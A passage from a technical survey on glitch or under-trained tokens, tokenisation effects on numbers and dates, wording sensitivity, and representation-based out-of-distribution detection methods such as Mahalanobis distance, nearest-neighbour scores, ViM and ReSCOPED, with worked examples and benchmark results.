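The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokeniser, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text its developers used to build that tokeniser, which probably explains much of the difference between the two models' results. For Qwen1.5, 83 percent of the tested tokens failed, so the 2 percent cutoff probably missed others.

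OLMo's developers supplied counts of its training tokens, so Land and Bartolo could check their indicators directly against them. The indicators tracked these counts across ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo prompted the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were among the 2 percent that the indicators ranked most suspect.

The prompt test shows that the model gives the right token a probability below 1 percent. It doesn't show whether the rest goes to one wrong word, which would be silent degradation, or is spread over many. But Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced such strings with other text and then failed to distinguish the original from the replacement.

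### Newer models

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models share a tokeniser of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-5. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found about 936 tokens with very short vectors, nearly all of them reserved tokens or odd single bytes. But many strange tokens, such as phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, had unusually long vectors, so a search for short vectors would have missed them. When Finke tested 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors, OpenAI's models recognised some and failed on many others.

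Finke also asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so the model's representation of the token may be adequate for recovering roughly what it means but too degraded for reproducing it.

Detection can also work without the embedding table. *GlitchProber* (2024) uses a small set of labelled examples to recognise such tokens from attention scores and other values in the intermediate layers. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour directly by having ten models repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of these tasks on 11.9 percent of its tokens and failed to repeat 6.8 percent. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 13.8 and 8.3 percent.

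These rates are far above Land and Bartolo's because a single wrong answer was enough to count as a failure. They don't show that vocabularies have become worse or that too little training caused each failure.

Tang and colleagues' repair gives better evidence of the cause. It replaces a failing token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same text, and leaves the model unchanged. With a split chosen separately for each token, the models passed all three tests on an average of 85 percent of the tokens they had failed. Since the models could do the tasks when the same text was split differently, the single token's vector was the main obstacle. Splitting a token into the two pieces from its last merge repaired only 38 to 44 percent of failing tokens in the three models tested.

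In one example, a model received the string "fortawesome" and described a game about building forts. It correctly described an icon library when given "fort awesome", with a space. A user who didn't know the library would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

A better vocabulary can reduce the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenisers that share 90 percent of their vocabulary. Filling the other 10 percent with multi-word tokens left far fewer under-trained tokens than filling it with more word pieces.

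### One number, different tokens

Tokenisers can also split familiar text into unhelpful pieces. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), recent GPT and Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits, and GPT-style tokenisers split longer numbers from the left. GPT-style tokenisers therefore split 4359 into 435 and 9, but 4,359 into 4, a comma and 359.

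The token 435 stands for 4,350 in 4359 and for 43,500 in 43590. The vector at 435 depends only on that token and earlier ones, so it cannot reflect how many digits follow. The layers have to compute the number's value at a later position.

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave language models 336 arithmetic problems in six number formats. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits 922,436.38 into 922, 436 and 38, with the punctuation between them. It splits the same number in the Indian format, 9,22,436.38, into 9, 22, 436 and 38. In a statistical model of the results, each additional token per digit was associated with about 40 percent lower odds of a correct answer.

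The way numbers are split into tokens does not fully explain the effect, however. The format common in continental Europe, 922.436,38, has the same digit tokens as the American one, with only the comma and the point swapped. Yet it had the largest effect of any format, cutting the odds of a correct answer to about a tenth. A model that was right 90 percent of the time would be right about 48 percent of the time. Reddy and colleagues point out that in training data, digit groups separated by points often come from internet addresses, which are not used in arithmetic.

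Evidence also conflicts on whether single-digit tokens help models handle numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in the format comparison that splits every number into digits, had consistently low accuracy on formatted numbers. But *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens gave better arithmetic. Those experiments are the stronger evidence, because commercial models also differ in size and training.

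Writing the numerals in another script, such as Devanagari or Thai, reduced accuracy by 66 to 87 percent on average. But in a separate test, three of the four large models correctly converted at least 89 percent of such numbers into ordinary digits. Much of the loss therefore looks like cognitive failure, where the information is available but the model doesn't use it. Adding a table of matching digits to the prompt helped more than any other prompt change.

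### Putting a date back together

Reddy and colleagues examined only answers, but Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, also examined how models internally process dates split across tokens. Llama 3 and GPT-4o split 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, into 102, 716 and 06. The first token combines the month with the first digit of the day, and the second combines the other digit of the day with the first two digits of the year. Slashes would force breaks between the day, the month and the year. On questions about dated events, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2 percent when dates were written as DD/MM/YYYY and 61.2 percent when they had no slashes.

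The researchers then gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats. In half of the pairs, both dates referred to the same day. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the vector at the last position to recognise these matching pairs. The table shows the first layer at which the probe reached 80 percent accuracy.

| Model size | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 |
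|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12 of 24 | never |
| 1.5 billion | 15 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| 3 billion | 8 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| 7 billion | 4 of 28 | 17 of 28 |

For the older dates, the comparison became readable much earlier in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones. A fragmented input therefore does not necessarily end up with a degraded representation, because later layers can repair it.

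Recent dates needed more layers even though they are more common in training data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to uneven splitting of the prefix "20", but they also report that Qwen's tokeniser splits dates into single digits. A simpler explanation is that two random dates from 2010 to 2025 share the first two digits of the year and often the third, so the probe has fewer differences to work with. If so, the smallest model failed partly because the comparison was harder, not because its vectors for recent dates were worse.

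A probe can also fail because the model has not yet computed the answer. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), models learned to write the results of calculations with the units digit first. When each digit was a separate output token, the probes could read only the units digit from the hidden states. When a model had to produce a number such as 578 as one token, it needed to work out the whole result at once, and its hidden states reflected this from the earliest layers. In a model that writes one digit at a time, an unreadable digit is not a sign of degradation, because the model doesn't need that digit until later.

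### When a rephrasing changes the answer

A model can change its answer when a prompt's layout or wording changes, even if the prompt contains only common tokens. Sclar and others found in 2023 that formatting alone could shift benchmark accuracy by tens of percentage points. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested how far a model's confidence protects against such changes. They gave eight open-weight models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, plus about 20 rephrasings of each problem on average. A language model had checked that each rephrasing kept the same correct answer. The tested models always chose the most likely next token, which rules out random sampling as the cause of any change.

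Confidence here is the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its original answer. After rephrasing, 38.1 percent of correct answers became wrong when confidence was below 85 percent, compared with 18.5 percent when it was at least 95 percent. The second figure ranged from 13 to 26 percent across the models.

These percentages appear to give the risk from a single rephrasing. The risk that at least one of many rephrasings turns a correct answer wrong is much higher. Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of the school mathematics problems in their original wording, but it solved every wording of only 38.2 percent.

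Thakur and colleagues found a change in behaviour but did not examine hidden states, so their study does not establish that the representations degraded. The models reasoned in steps, and a small difference near the start could have led to a different calculation even if the hidden states contained everything the problem required. The confidence figures are also for the original, correct answers, so we cannot tell how many of the later wrong answers were given with high confidence.

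Some of the failures may come from faulty rephrasings, since no person checked them. The most damaging kind rewrote a problem as a series of smaller questions and made 48.9 percent of correct answers wrong. In the paper's example, about the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. That reply may have been right, because the part of the rephrasing printed in the paper gives none of the thicknesses. Adding white space, which is very unlikely to change a problem's meaning, still made 11.7 percent of correct answers wrong.

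### Languages with little training data

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) examines models' internal vectors for languages that are rare in training data. It measures the average cosine similarity between vectors and their IsoScore, which rises as vectors spread more evenly across the available directions. In the final layer, vectors were more similar and less evenly spread for languages with less data. No other layer showed this pattern in all the models and on both measures.

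Average cosine similarity and IsoScore can also disagree. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on ten languages reduced the average cosine similarity by 0.020, and adding a penalty for similar vectors increased the reduction to 0.202. IsoScore did not change in the first case and fell by 0.003 in the second. The vectors pointed in less similar directions but were not spread more evenly, so a drop in similarity alone is weak evidence of a better representation.

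Retrieval tests show more directly whether the vectors work for a task. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs with SigLIP-2, which represents images and text as vectors that can be compared. The correct match ranked first for about 82 percent of queries in languages with plenty of data, but only 39 percent in languages with little. The study also tested whether information about the language was interfering with retrieval. Removing 128 directions that identify the language cut a classifier's accuracy at naming it from at least 90 percent to between 37 and 50 percent. Removing 128 random directions changed retrieval about as much, so the language signal was probably not the main cause of the poor results.

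### Pictures outside the known classes

An image classifier can be given a type of picture that none of its classes covers. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested two networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, on microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, which has no class for either type of image.

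For each type of picture, the study averaged the last vector before the classifier over 100 images and divided the result by its sum to get Q, the typical share of activity in each unit. It then divided each single image's vector by its sum to get P, and measured how far P was from Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q). For example, if Q gives two units half the activity each, an image that splits its activity 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.37, and one that splits it equally has a divergence of 0.

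Rangoli and microscope images differed from their own profiles much more than pictures of cats, dogs and cars did from theirs. The networks' labels were also scattered. The table shows the share of images that received the most common label.

| Type of picture | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoli | 22% | 14% |
| Microscope images | 15% | 12% |

The five most common labels together covered 37 to 63 percent of these images, compared with 89 to 99 percent for images of cats, dogs and cars. The contrast looks larger than it otherwise would because the labels for cats, dogs and cars were first merged into broader groups, such as all breeds of dog.

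No ImageNet label is right for a rangoli, so scattered labels are not errors in the usual sense. The study doesn't report how confident the networks were in those labels. Rangoli designs may also vary more than pictures of cats, in which case even a network trained on rangoli might produce less consistent vectors for them.

Consistent vectors do not prove that a representation is sound either, because inputs whose representations have collapsed onto one vector match their own profile perfectly. Dividing by the sum also removes the vector's overall size, so this measure cannot detect the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues found on unfamiliar inputs.

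The measure did respond to a change within a familiar type of scene. Pictures of Turkish roads differed more from a profile of Indian roads than other pictures of Indian roads did. The Indian pictures came from a separate dataset, so different cameras may account for part of this gap. Pictures of standing cats, however, fitted a profile of sleeping cats about as well as other pictures of sleeping cats did.

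## Scores that measure how unusual a representation is

Ponde and colleagues compared each image's vector with an average profile but did not account for how much each unit normally varies. A deviation of the same size is more unusual in a unit that rarely changes than in one that changes with every image. OOD scores computed from representations handle this in different ways, but they are all meant to detect unusual representations, such as that of the mattress on the road.

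### From reference data to a threshold

These scores share a procedure. An engineer chooses a layer, usually the last one before the output layer, and runs the reference data through the network to collect one vector per input. She then describes how the vectors are distributed, using statistics such as their mean and spread. A new input's score measures how poorly its vector fits that distribution, and she flags the input as unusual if the score passes a threshold. The procedure doesn't change the network, so it also works on a model that somebody else trained.

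A transformer computes a vector for every patch or token, so the engineer also has to decide how to reduce them to one. Many image models have a special summary position for this. For text, the usual choice is the average over all tokens. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that plain averaging can almost completely hide a small object in an image.

Setting the threshold takes only familiar data. Researchers typically set it so that 95 percent of held-out familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. This share is the miss rate, though papers often call it the false-positive rate because they count familiar inputs as the positives. A 95 percent threshold is convenient for comparing methods but too strict for many uses. On an ordinary road, it would reject 5 percent of frames, so a camera that records 30 frames per second would trigger an average of 1.5 false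 alarms every second.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the reference vectors have two entries, which vary independently around zero. The first has a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2, and the second has a variance of 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean, which is 1.5 standard deviations of the first entry and common. The point (0, 2) is only 2 units from the mean, but that is 4 standard deviations of the second entry and very rare. Squaring the numbers of standard deviations gives scores of 2.25 and 16, so the point nearer the mean is much more unusual.

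These scores are squared Mahalanobis distances. For a vector z, the general formula is

D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the mean of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The formula amounts to rotating the space so that the entries become uncorrelated, dividing each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, and adding up the results.

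The correction can make a large difference on real data. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared vectors of 10,000 harmless texts with vectors of 2,000 toxic ones. Plain distance from the mean harmless vector separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

Whether a score is high depends on the number of dimensions. The average D over the reference vectors equals the number of dimensions, so a score of 16 is extreme in two dimensions and average in 16. If the vectors follow a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions, about 95 percent of them score between 934 and 1,114. Hardly any lie near the mean, so a vector there would be unusual, but it would get the lowest score and be treated as ordinary.

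A classifier's vectors usually form a separate cloud for each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure the distance to the nearest class. They average the N_c reference vectors of each class c to get its mean μ_c. Next they subtract from each of the N reference vectors the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences:

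Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

For a new input, they calculate (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest result.

Lee and colleagues justify using one covariance matrix for all classes with a result from probability theory. If every class formed a normal distribution of the same shape, the probability of each class given the vector would have the form of a softmax. A network with a softmax need not have classes distributed this way, and Lee and colleagues claim only that it might. They checked by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, which was about as accurate as the softmax. This suggests that the class means are well placed, but detection depends more on how the vectors are distributed far from those means.

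*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a version that needs no labels, because it has a single mean and covariance matrix for all the reference data. It adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

A score computed without class labels can miss an unusual vector when the classes are far apart. Suppose two equally large classes form round clouds of vectors with a variance of 1 in each direction, one centred at (10, 0) and the other at (0, 10). No reference vector lies near (5, 5). The score by class is 50 at that point, which is very high for two dimensions. The score without labels is 0, because it treats the two clouds as one long cloud whose mean is (5, 5).

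### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and others proposed a score in 2022 that assumes nothing about the shape of the clouds. It rescales every reference vector to length 1 and stores them all. A new vector gets the same rescaling, and its score is the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector:

r_k(z) = ‖ z/‖z‖ − n_k ‖

where n_k is that neighbour. In the example with two clouds, the point (5, 5) ends up about 0.77 from the centre of either class after rescaling. A vector at the centre of a cloud has roughly two thirds of its class within 0.1. The score therefore exposes the gap between the clouds without any labels.

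The choice of k is a compromise. With k = 1, a single stray reference vector makes every input near it look familiar. With k = 50, a kind of input that occurs only 20 times in the reference data always looks unusual, because its fiftieth nearest neighbour has to be a different kind of input.

Storage is the main practical drawback. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, tested a related score, the average distance to the nearest neighbours, and kept 1.2 million vectors of 1,536 numbers each in memory, or about 1.8 billion numbers in total. Mahalanobis distance for the same network requires storing about 4 million numbers, for 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix.

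### The part outside the main subspace

Reference vectors usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in the rest. ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Wang and others introduced in 2022, scores a vector by how far it extends into the low-variance directions. It first finds the directions in which the reference vectors vary most, which span the main subspace. It then splits each new vector into a part inside that subspace and a residual outside it. If the main subspace in the first example is the direction with variance 4, the point (3, 0) has a residual of length 0 and the point (0, 2) has a residual of length 2.

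ViM differs from Mahalanobis distance in ignoring deviations inside the main subspace and treating all directions outside it alike. It also makes use of the classifier's output. It multiplies the residual's length r by a constant α and adds the result to the real logits l_1, l_2 and so on as the logit of an imaginary extra class. The score is the softmax probability of that class:

ViM(z) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ exp(l_i))

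The constant α makes the extra logit equal, on average over the reference data, to the largest real one. (Before any of this, the method shifts the vectors so that the logits have no constant terms.)

Suppose an input has real logits of 5, 1 and 1, and an extra logit of 4 for the imaginary class, which gives that class a probability of 26 percent. If another input has the same real logits but a residual twice as long, its extra logit is 8 and the probability rises to 95 percent. The classifier would be equally confident about both inputs, because its own softmax doesn't include the residual's length. ViM needs a classifier with logits, so it does not work on an encoder that produces only vectors.

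### Typicality from a small diffusion model

In many dimensions, almost no reference vectors lie near their own mean. Ganguly and colleagues confirmed this for 10,000 harmless texts, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers. The vectors lay within a narrow range of distances from the mean, forming something like a hollow shell. A vector is typical if it lies in that shell and atypical if it is too close to the mean or too far from it.

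ReSCOPED, a method from Barkley and colleagues, measures typicality with a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise. They add random noise to the reference vectors and train a small network of about 8 million parameters to undo it. The correction that the network makes to a vector gives an estimate of s(z), the gradient of the logarithm of the reference data's density. This gradient points towards places where reference vectors are more common, and it is longer where the density changes faster. ReSCOPED then computes

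T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), with κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z))

The curvature κ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the vector moves, summed over all dimensions. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it from a single random direction.

For example, for a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) is −z and κ is d, so T is the squared length of z divided by d. When d is large, nearly all samples have a T close to 1. A vector at the mean has a T of 0, and one twice as long as usual has a T of 4.

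In this special case, T is the Mahalanobis score divided by d, but ReSCOPED uses it differently. It fits a smooth curve to the values of T on the reference data and gives a high score to any input whose T is rare, whether high or low, so a vector at the mean would also get a high score. On real data, the usual value of T need not be 1, but Barkley and colleagues found that it was consistent for familiar inputs and different for unfamiliar ones.

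Too little noise leaves the method sensitive to trivial variation between vectors, and too much erases the structure it depends on. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level using two image sets, house numbers and celebrity faces, that also appear in their results. This gives those results a slight advantage, but a broad range of noise levels worked about equally well across all their models and tests. Training takes two minutes on one graphics processor. Scoring a vector from the language model Qwen3-4B takes 5.4 milliseconds, fast enough to check a prompt before the model begins its answer.

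### Frozen models without labels

Barkley and colleagues compared ReSCOPED with label-free Mahalanobis distance on 59 pairings of a model and a test, 51 with images and 8 with text. They left every model's weights unchanged and fitted both scores to unlabelled familiar data.

The image experiments mainly used DINOv3, a family of encoders that Meta trained without labels. The table gives AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3, with Mahalanobis distance before the slash and ReSCOPED after it. In the CIFAR column, CIFAR-10 is familiar and CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, is unfamiliar. In the other two columns, 200 ImageNet classes are familiar, and the unfamiliar images come from SSB-hard or NINCO, two difficult sets of photographs from classes outside ImageNet.

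| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-100 | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 / 0.864 | 0.714 / 0.617 | 0.700 / 0.612 |
| Base | 0.923 / 0.919 | 0.795 / 0.829 | 0.800 / 0.838 |
| Large | 0.970 / 0.969 | 0.865 / 0.855 | 0.908 / 0.910 |

On the two ImageNet tests, the average AUROC gap between Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.037 with the base model and 0.005 with the large one. Mahalanobis distance was ahead with the small model, but ReSCOPED was ahead with the base model. Even with the large model, the AUROCs on these tests were well below 1, so the gap did not shrink merely because both methods were close to perfect.

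The text tests used BERT, an older language model, and three sizes of Qwen3. In CLINC150, the familiar inputs are requests a digital assistant can handle, and the unfamiliar ones are requests outside its scope. In the SST test, film reviews are familiar and texts from other sources are unfamiliar.

| Language model | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 / 0.815 | 0.965 / 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 / 0.856 | 0.939 / 0.764 |
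| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 / 0.861 | 0.934 / 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 / 0.900 | 0.951 / 0.949 |

On SST, the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.175 to 0.002 with larger Qwen3 models. On CLINC150, the two methods already scored about the same with the smallest Qwen3, and larger models improved both scores.

Barkley and colleagues conclude that once a model is large enough, the representation matters more than the choice of detector. To see why, they compared the scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In larger DINOv3 models, the familiar images spread out more, but the unfamiliar ones moved outwards even further.

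Their results also bear on an older claim by Fort and others that detecting unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones requires fine-tuning the encoder with labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, ReSCOPED on the frozen large DINOv3 reached 0.943, close to the fine-tuned models. The text results are less conclusive. Qwen3-4B scored 0.903 on CLINC150 and the best fine-tuned BERT scored 0.821, but Qwen3-4B is a far larger model. On SST, the fine-tuned BERT scored higher, at 0.981.

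A larger model did not improve every result. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 to 0.983 with the large one. On SST, Mahalanobis distance did better with BERT than with any Qwen3 model. The evidence for the pattern comes from two model families with three sizes each, and from only two detectors.

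### Choosing a layer

Barkley and colleagues took their image vectors from the end of each encoder, but earlier layers can work better. Lee and colleagues found that, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance often gave higher AUROCs at earlier layers than at the last one, both for unfamiliar photographs and for images with small changes made to cause errors. This is probably because the last layers discard information that does not help distinguish the known classes, which can make the representations of unfamiliar inputs similar to those of familiar ones.

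The best layer depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, so Lee and colleagues compute a score at every layer and add the scores up using weights learned from validation examples. They tested this on another network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.899. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.939 at the last layer and 0.984 with all layers combined. Slightly changing each image to move it closer to its nearest class raised this to 0.991. The weights are a weakness because a layer that is useful for one kind of unfamiliar input may not be useful for another. Most later work uses only the last layer before the logits.

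### Why the length of a vector matters

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced much of this difference to the lengths of the representation vectors. In one of its examples, SwinV2-B, an image transformer that classifies 87.1 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, had a miss rate of 58.2 percent on NINCO. A vision transformer with only 84.5 percent accuracy had a miss rate of 31.3 percent.

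In SwinV2-B, vector lengths varied widely within each class, whereas nearly all vectors from a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions would have about the same length. The average length also differed between classes. Classes with longer vectors tend to be more spread out, so a single covariance matrix fits them badly.

Using a shared variance can give a familiar input a higher score than an unfamiliar one. Suppose that two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 7 along some direction, so the shared variance is (1 + 49)/2 = 25. An input 5 units from the mean of the narrow class is five standard deviations out for that class, but its score is 5²/25 = 1. An input 10.5 units from the mean of the wide class is 1.5 standard deviations out, which is common, but its score is 10.5²/25 ≈ 4.4.

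In SwinV2-B, the score largely followed the length of the vector, with long vectors scoring high and short ones low whether or not the image was familiar. Müller and Hein showed this by multiplying the vectors of unfamiliar images by a constant. Doubling the length reduced the miss rate to zero, while halving it made every unfamiliar image pass as familiar. All of them still passed when the vectors shrank to zero and so contained no information about the image.

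Müller and Hein found that synthetic images such as plain colours and simple noise tend to produce short feature vectors. Unfamiliar photographs often produced longer vectors than familiar ones, whereas Kang and colleagues observed shrinking features in other networks. A vector's length alone is therefore not a reliable sign of whether an input is unfamiliar.

They fix this by dividing every vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score, so that only its direction counts. This reduced SwinV2-B's miss rate on NINCO from 58.2 to 31.3 percent. The model also went from failing 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images to failing none, where failing means a miss rate of at least 10 percent. The false alarms came from 728 of the 1,000 known classes instead of 634, as one would expect if the shared covariance now fitted the classes more evenly.

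Across 44 models and five sets of unfamiliar images, normalisation cut the average miss rate from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. It helped in 41 models. Two of the three exceptions were trained with the augreg recipe, which already produces vectors that have nearly equal lengths and form clouds of similar shape. One of these two is the vision transformer with the 31.3 percent miss rate, which normalisation raised to 35.7 percent.

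### The shape of the cloud

Two networks whose vectors have length 1 can still differ in how those vectors spread over directions. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) study this in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* by writing the Mahalanobis score as a product, ‖δ‖² × W. Here δ is the deviation from the mean, and W is the average of 1/variance over all directions, weighted by how much of the squared deviation lies in each. In the first example, the product is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 for the point (3, 0) and 4 × 4 = 16 for (0, 2). The second point is closer to the mean but scores higher because its deviation lies in a direction where the reference data hardly vary.

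Janiak and colleagues computed the score from subsets of the directions to find out which ones help to detect unfamiliar images. Some models needed only a few directions, while others needed almost all of them. In one vision transformer, the directions with the least variance gave the best detection. Compressing the vectors to their main directions to save memory could therefore ruin the score on some models but not others. Directions with little variance also magnify errors in the estimated covariance. If the true variance is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, that direction gets twice the weight it should.

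Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the familiar data that predict how well detection will work. Their best predictor is the product of two numbers. The first is the local dimension, which describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, so the dimension is 2. The second is how steeply the variances within classes fall from the largest to the smallest. Models with a lower product tended to have lower miss rates. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor, and one model could be more than 10 points more accurate than another without detecting unfamiliar images any better.

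They also made normalisation adjustable by dividing each vector z by ‖z‖^β. Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 gives it length 1. At β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 100 end up with lengths 2 and 10, so the difference in length shrinks. The best β varied between models and between kinds of unfamiliar image, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

One has to choose β without seeing unfamiliar inputs. Janiak and colleagues calculate their predictor for a range of β values and pick the most pronounced turning point. Over 12 models, this gave an average miss rate of 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 for full normalisation and 37.2 for none. That gain is small next to the differences between models, whose miss rates ranged from about 25 to 46 percent.

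The theory behind the rule is also incomplete. Across models, a low value of the predictor is a good sign, but within a single model the rule usually selects the β that gives the highest value. Janiak and colleagues point out that a trend across models need not hold within each one. The predictor therefore seems more useful for choosing between models than for explaining why a particular adjustment works.

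### Comparison with scores from the output

All this effort is worthwhile only if it beats scores that anyone can compute from the model's output. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its answer. Energy, which Liu and others proposed in 2020, also uses the overall size of the logits:

E = −ln Σ exp(l_i)

An input with logits of 10 and 6 gets the same confidence as an input with logits of 4 and 0, but the first has an energy of −10.02 and the second has an energy of −4.02. The second input counts as more unusual because its energy is higher.

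Müller and Hein ran all of these scores except ReSCOPED on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar data. The table shows averages over their 44 models. The first two columns of numbers cover five sets of unfamiliar images. The last two cover only NINCO, whose makers checked its images by hand. But most of the other sets contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes.

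| Score | Miss rate, five sets | AUROC, five sets | Miss rate, NINCO | AUROC, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 0.850 | 58.9% | 0.841 |
| Energy | 53.0% | 0.815 | 58.6% | 0.802 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 0.866 | 61.5% | 0.841 |
| ViM | 41.9% | 0.891 | 54.9% | 0.866 |
| Mahalanobis by class | 42.5% | 0.891 | 53.8% | 0.881 |
| Mahalanobis by class, normalised | 34.9% | 0.912 | 42.9% | 0.907 |

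Normalised Mahalanobis distance has the best average in every column, but it still misses more than a third of the unfamiliar images. Using the representation does not guarantee an improvement. On NINCO, the nearest-neighbour score missed more images than softmax confidence did. On a ResNet-50 classifier trained by a different method, plain Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5 percent of the unfamiliar images in the five sets, while energy missed 47.3 percent. Normalisation reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 44.5 percent.

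These results qualify the conclusion that detectors converge as models improve. In the most accurate of the 44 models, which classifies 90.1 percent of ImageNet correctly, the miss rates were fairly close, at 27.0 percent for softmax confidence, 22.6 percent for energy and 17.7 percent for normalised Mahalanobis distance. Another model, with an accuracy of 89.4 percent, had miss rates of 45.5, 47.1 and 24.5 percent for the same scores. An accurate classifier's output can therefore be a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar, even when its vectors are a much better one. Barkley and colleagues found convergence between two scores that are both computed from the vectors.

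The AUROC of 0.908 that the large DINOv3 reached on NINCO without labels is not comparable to the 0.907 in the table. Barkley and colleagues measured the 0.908 on one model with 200 familiar classes, while the 0.907 is an average over 44 models with 1,000 familiar classes.

The ranking also depends on what the unfamiliar images look like. Ramalho and Miranda tested an older ImageNet classifier on photographs from ImageNet classes that it had not learned, and Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.835 compared with 0.818. Confidence did better on house numbers (0.938 compared with 0.906) and on CIFAR-10 (0.974 compared with 0.908). Ramalho and Miranda did not normalise the vectors, so simple, low-resolution images may have produced short vectors that looked familiar. Confidence was also better at predicting the classifier's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet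 photographs, which is a different task from recognising unfamiliar images.

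## What these scores miss

If two inputs have the same vector at some layer, any score computed from that vector alone is the same for both. This applies to Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and typicality, and more reference data or a better threshold would not separate the two inputs. Distance scores can therefore find outlying representations, but not an input whose representation has become identical to that of an ordinary input.

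If only some inputs collapse, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the AUROC. Suppose 60 percent of frames with a distant pedestrian have vectors distributed exactly like those of empty roads, while the other 40 percent have vectors far from them. The best possible score ranks the 40 percent above empty roads every time and the 60 percent above them half the time, so its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

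In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary classifier to 95 percent accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then gave it images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its vectors for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

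### Overlap in large encoders

Training an encoder on more varied images should lead it to keep more distinctions. To estimate how much the vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images still overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate them. A real detector has no labelled examples of unfamiliar images, so they treat this classifier's AUROC as a ceiling for every score computed from the vectors. They tested it on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the ceiling was below 0.95. Calling the remaining gap irreducible, as they do, is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate vectors that a linear one cannot.

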